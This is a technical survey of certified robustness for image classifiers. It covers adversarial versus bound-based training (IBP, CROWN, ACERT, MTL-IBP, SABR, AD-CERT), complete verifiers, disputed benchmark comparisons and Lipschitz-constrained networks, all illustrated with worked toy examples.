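The 19% comes from only 100 images, with a limit of one hour each, while the other networks had 120 seconds per image. Accuracy under PGD was nearly the same for a network that the verifier could rarely certify and one that it could almost always certify, so an evaluation by PGD alone would have missed the difference. Removing small weights helped even though the number of unstable units stayed nearly the same, probably because the verifier had fewer variables to handle.

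The stability loss in the last row adds the term

$$-\tanh(1 + u\,l)$$

for every ReLU, with $l$ and $u$ computed by interval arithmetic. The product $ul$ is negative exactly when the limits have opposite signs, so lowering this term pushes the unit towards being always on or always off.

On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, adding the stability loss raised proven accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. The network with the stability loss has a true robust accuracy of at most 22.74%, because the verifier found adversarial examples for the other images. For the network without it, the true value could be anywhere between 7.09% and 31.28%. The stability loss may therefore have made the network less robust even though proven accuracy rose.

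Some of the gap between attacks and certificates comes from weak attacks. For digits at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the network with the stability loss had 92.05% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. The verifier proved 80.68% of the images safe and found adversarial examples for the rest, except for 1% of the images. PGD had therefore overestimated the network's robustness by more than 10 percentage points, and even a perfect verifier could not have closed that part of the gap.

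IBP can be inaccurate even when every unit is stable, as it is for the two-unit network. Xiao and colleagues use a similar network, whose output is $(z + 2) + (-z + 2) = 4$, to motivate an improved interval arithmetic. Their method multiplies out the weights of units that are always on before taking absolute values, so the $z$ terms cancel. It would also give the exact answer in the two-unit example at $\varepsilon = 1$.

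### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

According to De Palma, the leading verifiers still combine branch and bound with fast linear bounds, and use multipliers to include further constraints. The successors to β-CROWN add more of these constraints. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) cites two methods, from 2022 and 2024, that add cutting planes, linear conditions that exclude impossible combinations of unit values. It also cites a 2025 method that uses linear constraints to shrink the region the verifier has to search. No published result seems to show how much these additions would narrow the gaps that Wang and colleagues measured.

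There is little sign of progress on larger networks. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) applied α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on β-CROWN, to PGD-trained seven-layer convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, the network had 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. They report the certified accuracy as approximately zero.

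Ten images are a small sample. Even if the verifier could certify a quarter of all images, it would fail on all ten randomly chosen ones about 6% of the time. But the result was the same for every network tested, including a digit classifier with 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Network size does not explain the result, because a digit classifier with the same architecture and verifier reached a certified accuracy of 98.53% when its training also lowered an IBP bound.

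*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) seems to contradict this. It reports 94% certification for PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10 "at small perturbations", also with α,β-CROWN methods, and negligible certification for IBP-trained ones. But certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, and the PGD-trained network of Melis and colleagues had a clean accuracy of only 88.67%. The 94% probably refers to a much smaller $\varepsilon$ or to a selected set of images. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, nearly every correctly classified image is easy to certify because few units are unstable.

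For small adversarially trained networks, complete verifiers have closed most of the gap that IBP and CROWN leave between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. For the larger networks that researchers now use as benchmarks, this gap is still nearly as large as the accuracy under attack.

### Minimising a lower bound

A further weakness of adversarial training is that it underestimates the worst-case loss when PGD misses the worst perturbation. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that the underestimate is largest for networks on which the attack performs badly, so these networks look more robust than they are and may "lure and mislead an optimizer".

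Suppose a training run could produce either of two networks. The first has a worst-case loss of 0.5, and the attack finds an input with that loss. The second has a worst-case loss of 2, but the highest loss the attack finds is 0.3. Adversarial training minimises the loss found by the attack, so it favours the second network. A method that minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss favours the first network if its bound for that network is below 2, because any upper bound for the second is at least 2.

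One known cause of this is training against attacks that take a single step along the gradient at the unaltered input. The network can learn a loss that curves sharply near each training input, so the gradient there is a poor guide to the loss in the rest of the perturbation set. The single-step attack then finds only a low loss, but a stronger attack can still fool the network.

Minimising an upper bound can also reduce accuracy, because training will avoid a good network if the bound is loose for it and may produce a less accurate one instead. In the two-unit example, the IBP bound gets worse even though the attack finds the exact worst input, so a weak attack is not the problem there.

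Raghunathan and colleagues derive an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer by bounding the slope of the logit difference. They take the largest slope over all patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, including patterns that no input produces. Finding this maximum is hard, so they relax the problem to a semidefinite program, which they also use in training.

In the two-unit network, the largest slope before the relaxation is the larger of $2p$ and $q$. The training step lowers it from 1.5 to 1.4, which raises the proven logit margin at $\varepsilon = 1$ from 1.5 to 1.6 and the certified radius from 2 to 2.14. This bound is less precise than CROWN's at $\varepsilon = 1$, but its radius grows in the same step that shrinks CROWN's, so a more precise verifier is not always better at detecting an improvement.

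A certificate may also be of little use for a network trained for a different certificate. Xiao and colleagues report that when Raghunathan and colleagues applied their method to a network trained with Wong and Kolter's, the robust accuracy they could prove was below 10%. Wong and Kolter's method did equally badly on a network trained with Raghunathan and colleagues' method.

### Two objectives in conflict

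*Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (Fan and Li, 2020) treats the adversarial loss and the IBP loss as two separate objectives. Adding them with fixed weights makes sense only if they do not compete, "which is rarely the case". Fan and Li therefore compare the two gradients. If their inner product is positive, the step follows the direction halfway between them, which lowers both losses. Otherwise, the method prioritizes one loss and removes from its gradient the part that would raise the other.

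In the two-unit example, the gradients with respect to $(p, q)$ are $(-2, 1)$ for the adversarial margin loss and $(2, 1)$ for the IBP margin loss. Their inner product is $-3$, so the objectives conflict. Removing the component of each gradient that opposes the other leaves $(-0.8, 1.6)$ for the adversarial loss and $(0.8, 1.6)$ for the IBP loss. Steps of size 0.1 have the following effects.

| Step | True worst-case logit margin | IBP bound |
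|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial gradient | 3 | 0.2 |
| IBP gradient | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Adversarial gradient, harmful part removed | 2.82 | 0.5 |
| IBP gradient, harmful part removed | 2.5 | 0.82 |

The conflict also occurs in reverse, since the plain IBP step doubles the proven logit margin but lowers the true one. Each corrected step improves one margin and leaves the other unchanged. In a deep network, this holds only approximately and only for small steps, because both gradients change with the parameters.

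Fan and Li use the Frank-Wolfe gap to decide which loss takes priority. This gap measures how far an attack is from a local maximum. If it is below a threshold, they trust the attack and favour the adversarial loss. The threshold shrinks to zero during training, so they mostly favour the IBP loss in later steps. Their method reduced the share of test images that IBP could not verify by 9.1% to 31.9% compared with adding the losses at equal, fixed weights. Part of this gain may come from their use of running averages of past gradients to compute the weights, which makes training more stable.

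## Training on the certified bound itself

Adversarial training can weaken a verifier's proof because the training loss doesn't include the verifier's bound. Certified training includes it, most commonly by taking gradient steps on the upper bound that interval bound propagation (IBP) gives for the worst-case cross-entropy. This bound covers every allowed perturbation, so training doesn't rely on an attack that might miss the worst one. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient of the bound except at points where it isn't differentiable. Any decrease in the loss therefore improves the certified bound, at least at the $\varepsilon$ used for training. Whether the certified radius also grows depends on how that $\varepsilon$ compares with the radius.

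### The sublevel-set argument for the bound

Let $\bar L(\theta, \varepsilon)$ be the IBP margin loss, the upper bound that IBP computes on one input's margin loss over all perturbations of $\ell_\infty$ norm at most $\varepsilon$. The certified logit margin is $-\bar L$, so a step that lowers $\bar L$ at some $\varepsilon$ raises this margin there by the same amount. The certified radius $R$ is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which $\bar L$ reaches zero. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) prove in *Adaptive Certified Training* that $\bar L$ is continuous and nondecreasing in $\varepsilon$ for feed-forward networks with nondecreasing activation functions.

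Suppose a step lowers $\bar L$ at the training $\varepsilon$ and changes the radius from $R_0$ to $R_1$. If $\varepsilon = R_0$, the bound at $\varepsilon$ was zero and is now negative, so $R_1 > R_0$. If $\varepsilon < R_0$, the bound was already negative, and the step guarantees only that $R_1 > \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon > R_0$, the step guarantees that $R_1 > \varepsilon$ if it brings the bound below zero, and otherwise guarantees nothing about the radius.

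Examples A and B show that the radius can shrink in the last two cases. IBP is exact for a single linear layer, so the steps in those examples were also steps on the IBP margin loss. The certified radius fell from 4 to 3.92 with $\varepsilon = 1$, and from 1 to 0.77 with $\varepsilon = 8$.

The certified radius can grow even when the decision boundary moves closer to the input. In the two-unit network from the discussion of verifiers, an IBP step of size 0.1 changes $(p, q)$ from $(0.5, 1.5)$ to $(0.3, 1.4)$. The boundary distance falls from 6 to 3.75, which makes the network easier to fool, but the certified radius grows from 1.2 to 1.5 because the bound becomes tighter.

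### Training at each input's own radius

The argument works best at $\varepsilon = R$, and the radius $R$ differs between inputs. Nurlanov and colleagues therefore train on each input at its current certified radius, much as Ding and colleagues train on each input at its current boundary distance. The radius is easier to find with IBP because it is the zero of a function of one variable, whereas finding the nearest boundary point requires a search over all perturbations.

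The gradient of the radius follows from the implicit function theorem. As the parameters change, the bound at the moving radius stays zero, so

$$\nabla_\theta \bar L(\theta, R) + \frac{\partial \bar L}{\partial \varepsilon}(\theta, R)\, \nabla_\theta R = 0, \qquad \nabla_\theta R = -\frac{\nabla_\theta \bar L(\theta, R)}{\partial \bar L/\partial \varepsilon}.$$

For a single input, a gradient descent step on the IBP margin loss at $\varepsilon = R$ thus moves the parameters in the direction that increases the certified radius fastest. In the two-unit network, $\bar L = (2p + q)\varepsilon - 3$ near the radius of 1.2. The parameter gradient there is $(2.4, 1.2)$ and the slope in $\varepsilon$ is 2.5, so $\nabla_\theta R = -(2.4, 1.2)/2.5 = (-0.96, -0.48)$. Differentiating $R = 3/(2p + q)$ directly gives the same result.

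The theorem requires $\bar L$ to be continuously differentiable near the radius and its slope in $\varepsilon$ to be nonzero. The second condition can fail in a ReLU network. Take the input $x = 0$ and the logit margin

$$m(x) = b + \mathrm{relu}(x + 1) - \mathrm{relu}(x - 3).$$

IBP's lower bound on it is $b + \mathrm{relu}(1 - \varepsilon) - \mathrm{relu}(\varepsilon - 3)$, which equals $b$ for every $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 3. The certified radius is 0.99 when $b = -0.01$ and 3.01 when $b = 0.01$. Because the radius jumps as $b$ passes zero, it has no gradient with respect to $b$ there. Nurlanov and colleagues found no such flat stretches in their trained networks, and their general definition of the radius takes the smallest zero if the bound has several.

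Their method, ACERT, locates the zeros for a whole batch at once with a standard root-finding routine. Two iterations per training step are accurate enough, and each step takes about 3.3 times as long as in FastIBP, an efficient version of ordinary IBP training. ACERT also caps each radius at $\varepsilon_{\max}$. Once an input is certified beyond the cap, further steps guarantee only that its radius stays above $\varepsilon_{\max}$.

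On CIFAR-10 with a cap of $8.8/255$, FastIBP reached 48.94% clean accuracy and an average certified radius of 41.2% of the cap. ACERT reached 62.21% clean accuracy and a radius of 41.8% of the cap. Much of this advantage disappears if FastIBP also trains on unaltered images, with weights tuned to balance the two goals, because it then reaches 62.84% and 40.7%. ACERT's gain is larger among networks with high clean accuracy. At 75% clean accuracy, its average radius is 18% of the cap, compared with 9% for FastIBP.

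ACERT still needs a warm-up in which the cap rises gradually from zero. Without one, clean accuracy fell from 62.21% to 52.65%. Nurlanov and colleagues suspect that inputs with large certified radii constrain the network too strongly early in training.

### Batches, step sizes and kinks

For a batch, the division by the slope in $\varepsilon$ matters, and ACERT leaves it out. It minimises the average cross-entropy of the IBP bounds, each computed at its own input's radius. Suppose two inputs both have a certified radius of 1, and a parameter $t$, currently zero, affects their bounds as follows:

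$$\bar L_1 = 10(\varepsilon - 1) - 2t, \qquad \bar L_2 = (\varepsilon - 1) + t.$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, raising $t$ lowers the mean of the two bounds, so a gradient step on that mean increases $t$. At $t = 0.1$ the radii are 1.02 and 0.90, and their average drops to 0.96. The first bound is ten times as steep in $\varepsilon$, so the same drop in loss adds only a tenth as much to its radius. Dividing each bound's gradient by that bound's slope in $\varepsilon$ would give the gradient of the average radius and reverse the step. The step would then enlarge the second radius and shrink the first, since no change to $t$ can enlarge both.

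With more than two classes, cross-entropy is a further approximation. At an input's certified radius, the bound for the strongest rival class is zero, but cross-entropy also falls when the bounds for weaker rivals fall. A training step can therefore lower the loss while raising the strongest rival's bound, which determines the radius.

A gradient step that is too large can also shrink the certified radius. The IBP bound depends on the absolute values of the weights, so it has a kink wherever a weight crosses zero. Consider a network of two linear layers with a single weight each, $u = 0.1$ and $v = 3$, and the logit margin $1 + uvx$ at the input $x = 0$. Its IBP margin loss is $|u||v|\varepsilon - 1$, and its certified radius is $1/|uv| = 3.33$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a gradient step of size 0.1 moves $u$ past zero to $-0.2$, and the radius falls to 1.67. A step of size 0.01 instead increases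 the radius to 4.76.

Even a tiny step can shrink the certified margin at a point where the bound has a kink. If two rival classes tie for the highest bound, a step that lowers one rival's bound may raise the other's. The same problem arises when two perturbations are equally bad.

### Why tighter bounds often train worse

Training on a tighter bound such as CROWN's has often given worse networks than training on IBP's, even though IBP loses much more precision. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović and colleagues explain this by two other properties of a bound, its continuity and its sensitivity to small changes in the network. In a five-layer digit network after ordinary training, they found that CROWN's bounds had more discontinuities than those of the other relaxations because CROWN adapts its lower line to each unit. DeepZ, another tight relaxation, is continuous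 but was highly sensitive from very early in training.

The jumps in CROWN's bound come from the slope $\alpha$ of its lower line under an unstable ReLU. A common rule sets $\alpha = 1$ if the unit's upper limit is farther from zero than its lower limit, and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise. Take the logit margin $2 + \mathrm{relu}(x + t)$ with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. For small $t$, the true minimum is 2, and IBP gives this value. CROWN proves 2 if $t$ is slightly negative, since the lower line is then zero. If $t$ is slightly positive, the lower line is $x + t$, and CROWN proves only $1 + t$.

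A training step that moves $t$ from $-0.01$ to $0.01$ therefore lowers the certified logit margin by 0.99, and the gradient does not reflect this drop. At $t = 0.01$, following the gradient raises $t$, which improves the bound slowly, even though lowering $t$ by slightly more than 0.01 would undo the whole drop. Jumps also undermine training at an input's own radius, because a bound that jumps across zero may never equal zero, so there may be no root to find.

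Balauca and colleagues have tried to remedy this by smoothing the training loss. Averaging the bound over Gaussian noise in the parameters turns each jump into a slope. In the example, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in $t$, the derivative of the certified logit margin at $t = 0.01$ changes from $1$ to about $-3.4$, so the step now lowers $t$. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the step improves the average certificate of nearby networks, and the network that training produces may still lie on the wrong side of a jump. Estimating the average by sampling also takes several evaluations of the bound per step.

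Recent measurements show that the paradox does not hold at every perturbation size. CROWN-IBP computes IBP bounds for the intermediate layers and a CROWN bound for the output, and usually shifts towards pure IBP during training. Kaulen and colleagues retuned both methods on CIFAR-10. At $\varepsilon = 2/255$, CROWN-IBP certified 60.94% of the test images and IBP 55.99%, and CROWN-IBP also had higher clean accuracy. The best settings kept considerable weight on the CROWN bound until the end of training. At $8/255$, that weight had to drop almost to zero, and CROWN-IBP certified slightly fewer images than IBP. Discontinuity may still explain why tight bounds are hard to train on, but poor tuning caused part of their poor results at small perturbation sizes.

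### Mixing attacks with bounds

The methods that now certify the most images do not minimise an upper bound at all. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss,

$$(1 - \alpha)\,\ell_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{IBP}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

SABR uses PGD to find a perturbation, then computes the IBP loss over a small box around that perturbation, shifting the box if necessary to keep it inside the perturbation set.

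Neither the mixed loss nor the SABR loss is guaranteed to be at least as large as the true worst-case loss. Suppose the true worst-case loss is 0.5, PGD finds 0.4, IBP gives 3, and $\alpha = 0.01$. The mixed loss is then 0.426, which is below the true value. The SABR loss does not account for adversarial examples outside its small box. A training step on either loss may therefore raise both the true worst-case loss and the IBP bound. These losses are used only for training, and a verifier has to certify the finished network separately.

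Mixing the two losses can still give a better direction than either loss alone. In the two-unit network, the adversarial step loosens the IBP bound and the IBP step brings the boundary closer. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the average of the two margin-loss gradients is $(0, 1)$, so a step of size 0.1 lowers $q$ to 1.4 and leaves $p$ unchanged. This step increases the certified radius from 1.2 to 1.25 and the boundary distance from 6 to 7.5. For every $\alpha$ between $3/8$ and $5/8$, small steps improve both the true worst-case logit margin at $\varepsilon = 1$ and its certified value.

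In real networks, the benefit depends on the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with the settings from the original papers and certified them with CROWN. On CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, CROWN certified more images for plain IBP training (53.21%) than for the mixed losses MTL-IBP (50.09%) and SABR (46.29%). But the original papers used branch and bound, which certified 63.24% for MTL-IBP and 62.84% for SABR. No verifier could certify that many images for the retrained IBP network, because an attack had already reduced its accuracy to 57.50%.

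Pure IBP training makes a network very easy to verify but lowers its clean accuracy, which caps certified accuracy. The mixed losses trade some of this ease for accuracy, and branch and bound can verify the resulting networks, but only up to a point. Melis and colleagues lowered the weight of the IBP loss in their own mixed objective from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

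AD-CERT replaces the adversarial part of the mixed loss with a term for matching a teacher, a second network already trained with ordinary adversarial training. The new network learns to give attacked images the class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones, while the IBP loss keeps the new network's bounds small. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target for each logit difference, whereas ordinary adversarial training rewards ever larger logits.

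On CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, the teacher was the seven-layer network that α,β-CROWN could prove almost nothing about. The new network's accuracy under AutoAttack was four points lower, at 68.39%, but the verifier certified 65.08% of the images. The accuracy loss was much larger at $8/255$, where clean accuracy fell from the teacher's 73.55% to 53.69% and certified accuracy was 35.84%.

### Disputed results

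The table takes its AD-CERT results from Melis and colleagues and its results for the older methods from Kaulen and colleagues. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10, $2/255$ | CIFAR-10, $8/255$ | Tiny ImageNet, $1/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
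| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

Melis and colleagues present AD-CERT as the best method for ReLU networks in all three settings, but they compared it with earlier published figures, in which MTL-IBP certified 27.73% on Tiny ImageNet. With better tuning, MTL-IBP certifies 30.67%, about 2.5 points more than AD-CERT. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT leads the best retuned method by about half a point. That lead may be due to chance, because Kaulen and colleagues observed standard deviations of up to half a point between runs that differed only in random seed.

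The comparison with De Palma's CC-DIST, which also uses a robust teacher, depends even more on the setup. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$ is 5.4 percentage points higher when both methods use the same code, teacher and settings. But their version of CC-DIST reached 59.80%, whereas De Palma reported 64.60%, which is close to AD-CERT's result. They acknowledge that further tuning and a different teacher might narrow the gap.

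Kaulen and colleagues object to comparing methods by one network each, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched 300 configurations per method and setting and kept those that no other configuration beat on both measures. At a perturbation size of $2/255$, SABR usually gave higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP slightly higher certified accuracy. At $8/255$, even plain IBP remained competitive for some trade-offs, and they conclude that progress at large perturbation sizes has stalled.

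Their figures are probably too high as well, because they followed common practice and chose the configurations by their results on the test images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search at $2/255$ and held back a fifth of the training images for choosing configurations, every method did worse on the test set. Part of the drop could come from the smaller training set, if the networks did not train on the held-back images.

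The search also suggests that, at a perturbation size of $2/255$, improving certified accuracy under a fast bound is not a reliable way to improve it under branch and bound. To save time, the search ranked networks by fast bounds and ran branch and bound only on the best. For the ten MTL-IBP configurations that it verified fully at $2/255$, the rank correlation between certified accuracy under CROWN and under branch and bound was only 0.33. At $8/255$ it was 0.98.

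### Certified training as a defence against attacks

Training on a bound can move the boundary closer, and it usually makes networks easier to attack, but De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found exceptions in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*. They studied training against single-step attacks, which takes little compute but can leave a network with almost no accuracy under PGD, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Adding IBP through a mixed loss called Exp-IBP prevented this in common test settings. In some of them, the network matched or beat one trained against five-step PGD.

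With shallower networks and longer training, training purely on IBP's upper bound, though it is loose, protected against real attacks better than training on the lower bound from ten-step PGD at large perturbation sizes on CIFAR-10. De Palma and colleagues also propose replacing the IBP loss with ForwAbs, a penalty that takes less computation because it needs only a single network evaluation. It can also prevent catastrophic overfitting.

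They also observed some influence in the other direction. Networks trained against attacks with more steps had a lower IBP loss, and the loss of networks trained against five-step and ten-step PGD fell as $\varepsilon$ grew. A lower IBP loss does not necessarily mean larger certified radii, because the loss also depends on the scale of the logits.

### Checking every update

Gradient steps don't guarantee that certified radii won't shrink, but a training program can enforce this by recomputing the radii after each proposed step. If any has shrunk, the program tries a smaller step or rejects the update. This requires no assumption about smoothness or ties because the program checks the finished update.

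The compute needed for the check depends on how many inputs it covers. An IBP bound takes about two network evaluations, so checking one batch is quick, but the step may still worsen the results for every image outside it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or about 390 batches of 128. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, checking all of them at one $\varepsilon$ takes roughly 130 times as much as the training step itself. Finding each radius takes a few further evaluations. Branch and bound is too slow to run at every step. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their selected MTL-IBP networks for a single setting. Lowering the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change which networks were selected as best.

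A strict rule may also stop training. For the linear classifier with inputs $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, every change in the direction of the weights brings the boundary closer to one of the inputs, so the program would reject every useful step. A more practical rule would reject only updates that push the radius of an already certified input below a fixed $\varepsilon$. Radii above $\varepsilon$ could then shrink to let others grow.

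Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, certify a region of parameters before updating the model. They give every weight an interval and use IBP to bound the network's behaviour for all weights within these intervals at once. An optimiser enlarges the intervals as far as the required property allows, and a final check confirms that the property holds for every combination of weights within them. Updates from any algorithm are then safe if the program moves each weight that has left its interval back to the nearest endpoint.

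Their property is accuracy on an earlier task, which they want a network to keep while it learns new ones. Certifying a box takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass, but finding a large one takes many such passes. Learning two digit tasks in sequence took 43 seconds with their method, including 13 to compute the box, compared with 16 seconds for unconstrained training. The largest box was not the most useful, because continued optimisation widened the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output and left little room for the weights that the next task needed.

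Accuracy on a sample of images can be used to infer accuracy on new ones, with an allowance for chance. For 10,000 independent images not used to choose the box, the allowance is 1.5 percentage points at 99% confidence. This guarantee covers only average accuracy, so individual images that were classified correctly may still become misclassified.

The same technique can protect a certified radius if both the input and the weights range over intervals. In the two-unit network, let $p$ range from 0 to 0.5 and $q$ from 0 to 1.5, so the current parameters are at the box's upper corner, $(0.5, 1.5)$. The IBP radius is $3/(2p + q)$, which is 1.2 at that corner and at least 1.2 everywhere else in the box. The adversarial step would move the parameters to $(0.7, 1.4)$ and shrink the radius to 1.07. Clamping the parameters to the box gives $(0.5, 1.4)$ instead, which increases the radius to 1.25.

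Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did not test certified radii. Such a box of weights would also be much smaller in a deep network, because uncertainty in an early layer's weights widens the intervals in every later layer, so the optimiser tends to leave the early layers almost no freedom to change. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they kept a pre-trained 18-layer network fixed and computed boxes only for the classifier on top of it.

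## Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Boxes of weights protect a certified radius by limiting how far each weight may move, while Lipschitz networks limit how fast the logits can change with the input. This limit is known and holds for all inputs, so one evaluation of the network gives the certified radius without a separate verifier. If the design fixes the limit in advance, any training step that raises an input's logit margin also enlarges its certified radius, but an adversarial training step may lower that margin.

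### From margin to radius

Let $K$ be a Lipschitz constant of the whole logit vector in the Euclidean norm (and no longer the number of classes), so that

$$\|z(x + \delta) - z(x)\| \le K\|\delta\|.$$

Suppose a perturbation changes the logits by a vector $v$. The difference $z_y - z_j$ falls most, for a given length of $v$, if the true class loses $\|v\|/\sqrt 2$ and the rival gains the same amount. The fall is then $\sqrt 2\,\|v\|$, which is at most $\sqrt 2 K\|\delta\|$. If $m(x)$ is the logit margin at the unaltered input, it follows that

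$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} m(x + \delta) \ge m(x) - \sqrt 2 K\varepsilon, \qquad R = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt 2 K},$$

where $R$ is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. It is a cruder version of Fazlyab and colleagues' formula, which uses a separate constant for each pair of classes.

A training step enlarges the certified radius $R$ only if it raises the ratio of the logit margin to the Lipschitz constant $K$. If the margin grows from 2 to 3 while $K$ grows from 1 to 2, $R$ falls from 1.41 to 1.06.

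A large logit margin is little evidence of robustness if $K$ is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary 56-layer network whose logit margin at one CIFAR-10 image is 10.2 but drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network certifies a radius of 0.24 for the same image.

Computing the smallest valid $K$ is NP-hard, so programs multiply the constants of the layers. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's is 1. The product is often far too large, because one layer may shrink the directions that another stretches. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, the two together leave every vector unchanged, but the product of their constants is 4. The certified radius is then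 four times smaller than it could be.

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated this loss for a small network. After normal training, the product was about 40 times the steepest slope that a search found.

They also compared the distance at which an attack succeeded with the radius that the steepest slope near each input would give. The distance was 1.8 times this radius after normal training and more than 2.4 times after adversarial training. So adversarial training made a Lipschitz certificate looser here, even before the error from multiplying layers. (Both figures are estimates, since neither the slope search nor the attack is exact.)

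### Putting the constant into the loss

Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training adds $\sqrt 2 K\varepsilon$ to the logit of every incorrect class before computing the cross-entropy. No perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can raise an incorrect class's logit relative to the correct class's by more than that, so the resulting loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, as in IBP training.

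The sublevel-set argument therefore applies, with its usual limits. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the step that raises the margin from 2 to 3 and $K$ from 1 to 2 also raises the certified logit margin from 1.29 to 1.59. With two classes, the training loss falls from 0.24 to 0.19. The certified radius still shrinks, though it stays above $\varepsilon$.

The method estimates each layer's constant by power iteration, which applies the layer to a vector repeatedly until the vector points in the direction that the layer stretches most. One iteration per training step is enough if the program keeps the vector from the previous step, and it adds about as much computation as one extra image in the batch. Power iteration approaches the constant from below, so the training loss may be slightly below a true upper bound, and the final certificate needs a more careful calculation.

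On the small network, the method raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. That is larger than 0.97, the median distance at which an attack found adversarial examples for the normally trained network. A 16-layer network for photographs of house numbers gained less, with a median certified radius of only about 0.03. Its accuracy under attacks of size 0.5 rose from 21.0% to 55.1%, while its clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. Changes to the architecture raised the median radius above 0.08, but accuracy dropped to 86%. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that if the target $\varepsilon$ is extremely large, the best solution is a network that ignores its input.

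Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an extra class that means "not certified". If the network predicts class $j$, the extra logit is

$$z_\bot = \max_{i \ne j}\,(z_i + K_{ij}\,\varepsilon),$$

where $K_{ij}$ bounds how fast $z_j - z_i$ can change. The extra class loses to $j$ exactly when the certified radius exceeds $\varepsilon$. It is never the correct label, so ordinary cross-entropy training discourages it. Lipschitz-margin training raises all rivals' logits, including those of classes whose boundaries are far away, whereas here only the most threatening rival determines the extra logit.

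On CIFAR-10 with Euclidean $\varepsilon = 36/255$, this method certified 58.4% of test images. Its clean accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 85.7% for normal training. The certificate used a Lipschitz constant of 15.8, but the steepest slope found by a search was 11.0. If 11.0 were the true constant, certified accuracy would be about 64%.

Leino and colleagues prove that whenever local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of inputs, some other classifier can certify the same inputs with one global constant, even though that constant has to cover the classifier's steepest point. Their proof constructs this classifier from distances between the inputs, and it doesn't show that training would find it.

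### Layers that cannot stretch

A network's design can also ensure that $K$ never exceeds 1. If no layer stretches any vector, neither does the network. Most designs use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector and keep its length. Layers that change the number of features instead use semi-orthogonal matrices, which *LOT* (2022) describes as "non-expansive".

Dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value would also reduce its Lipschitz constant to 1. But the matrix would then shrink inputs along most other directions, and after many layers little of the difference between two inputs might remain. Orthogonal layers avoid this loss, and the product of their Lipschitz constants is a tight bound on the network's.

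Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to obtain such layers. A penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$ brings each matrix closer to orthogonal but doesn't make it exactly orthogonal, so it doesn't guarantee a strict bound.

A parameterisation computes the weights from an unrestricted trainable matrix $\theta$, for example as $W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$, which is orthogonal for every $\theta$. In two dimensions this $W$ is a rotation, and a gradient step of any size only changes its angle. But making each kernel orthogonal does not make a whole convolution orthogonal, as *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) notes. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore constructs a reflection separately for each spatial frequency.

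In the third approach, the optimiser updates $W$ directly but moves along the surface of orthogonal matrices. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this by multiplying $W$ by a nearly orthogonal matrix at each update.

With $K = 1$ fixed, the certified radius is $m(x)/\sqrt 2$, so a training step that raises an input's logit margin by 0.1 adds 0.07 to its certified radius. This holds for large steps and at kinks. As in IBP training, the decision boundary may still move closer to the input. Suppose the margin is 1 and falls by 0.5 per unit of distance towards the boundary, so that the boundary is 2 away and the certified radius is 0.71. If a step raises the margin to 1.2 and the slope to 1, the certified radius grows to 0.85, but the distance to the boundary shrinks to 1.2.

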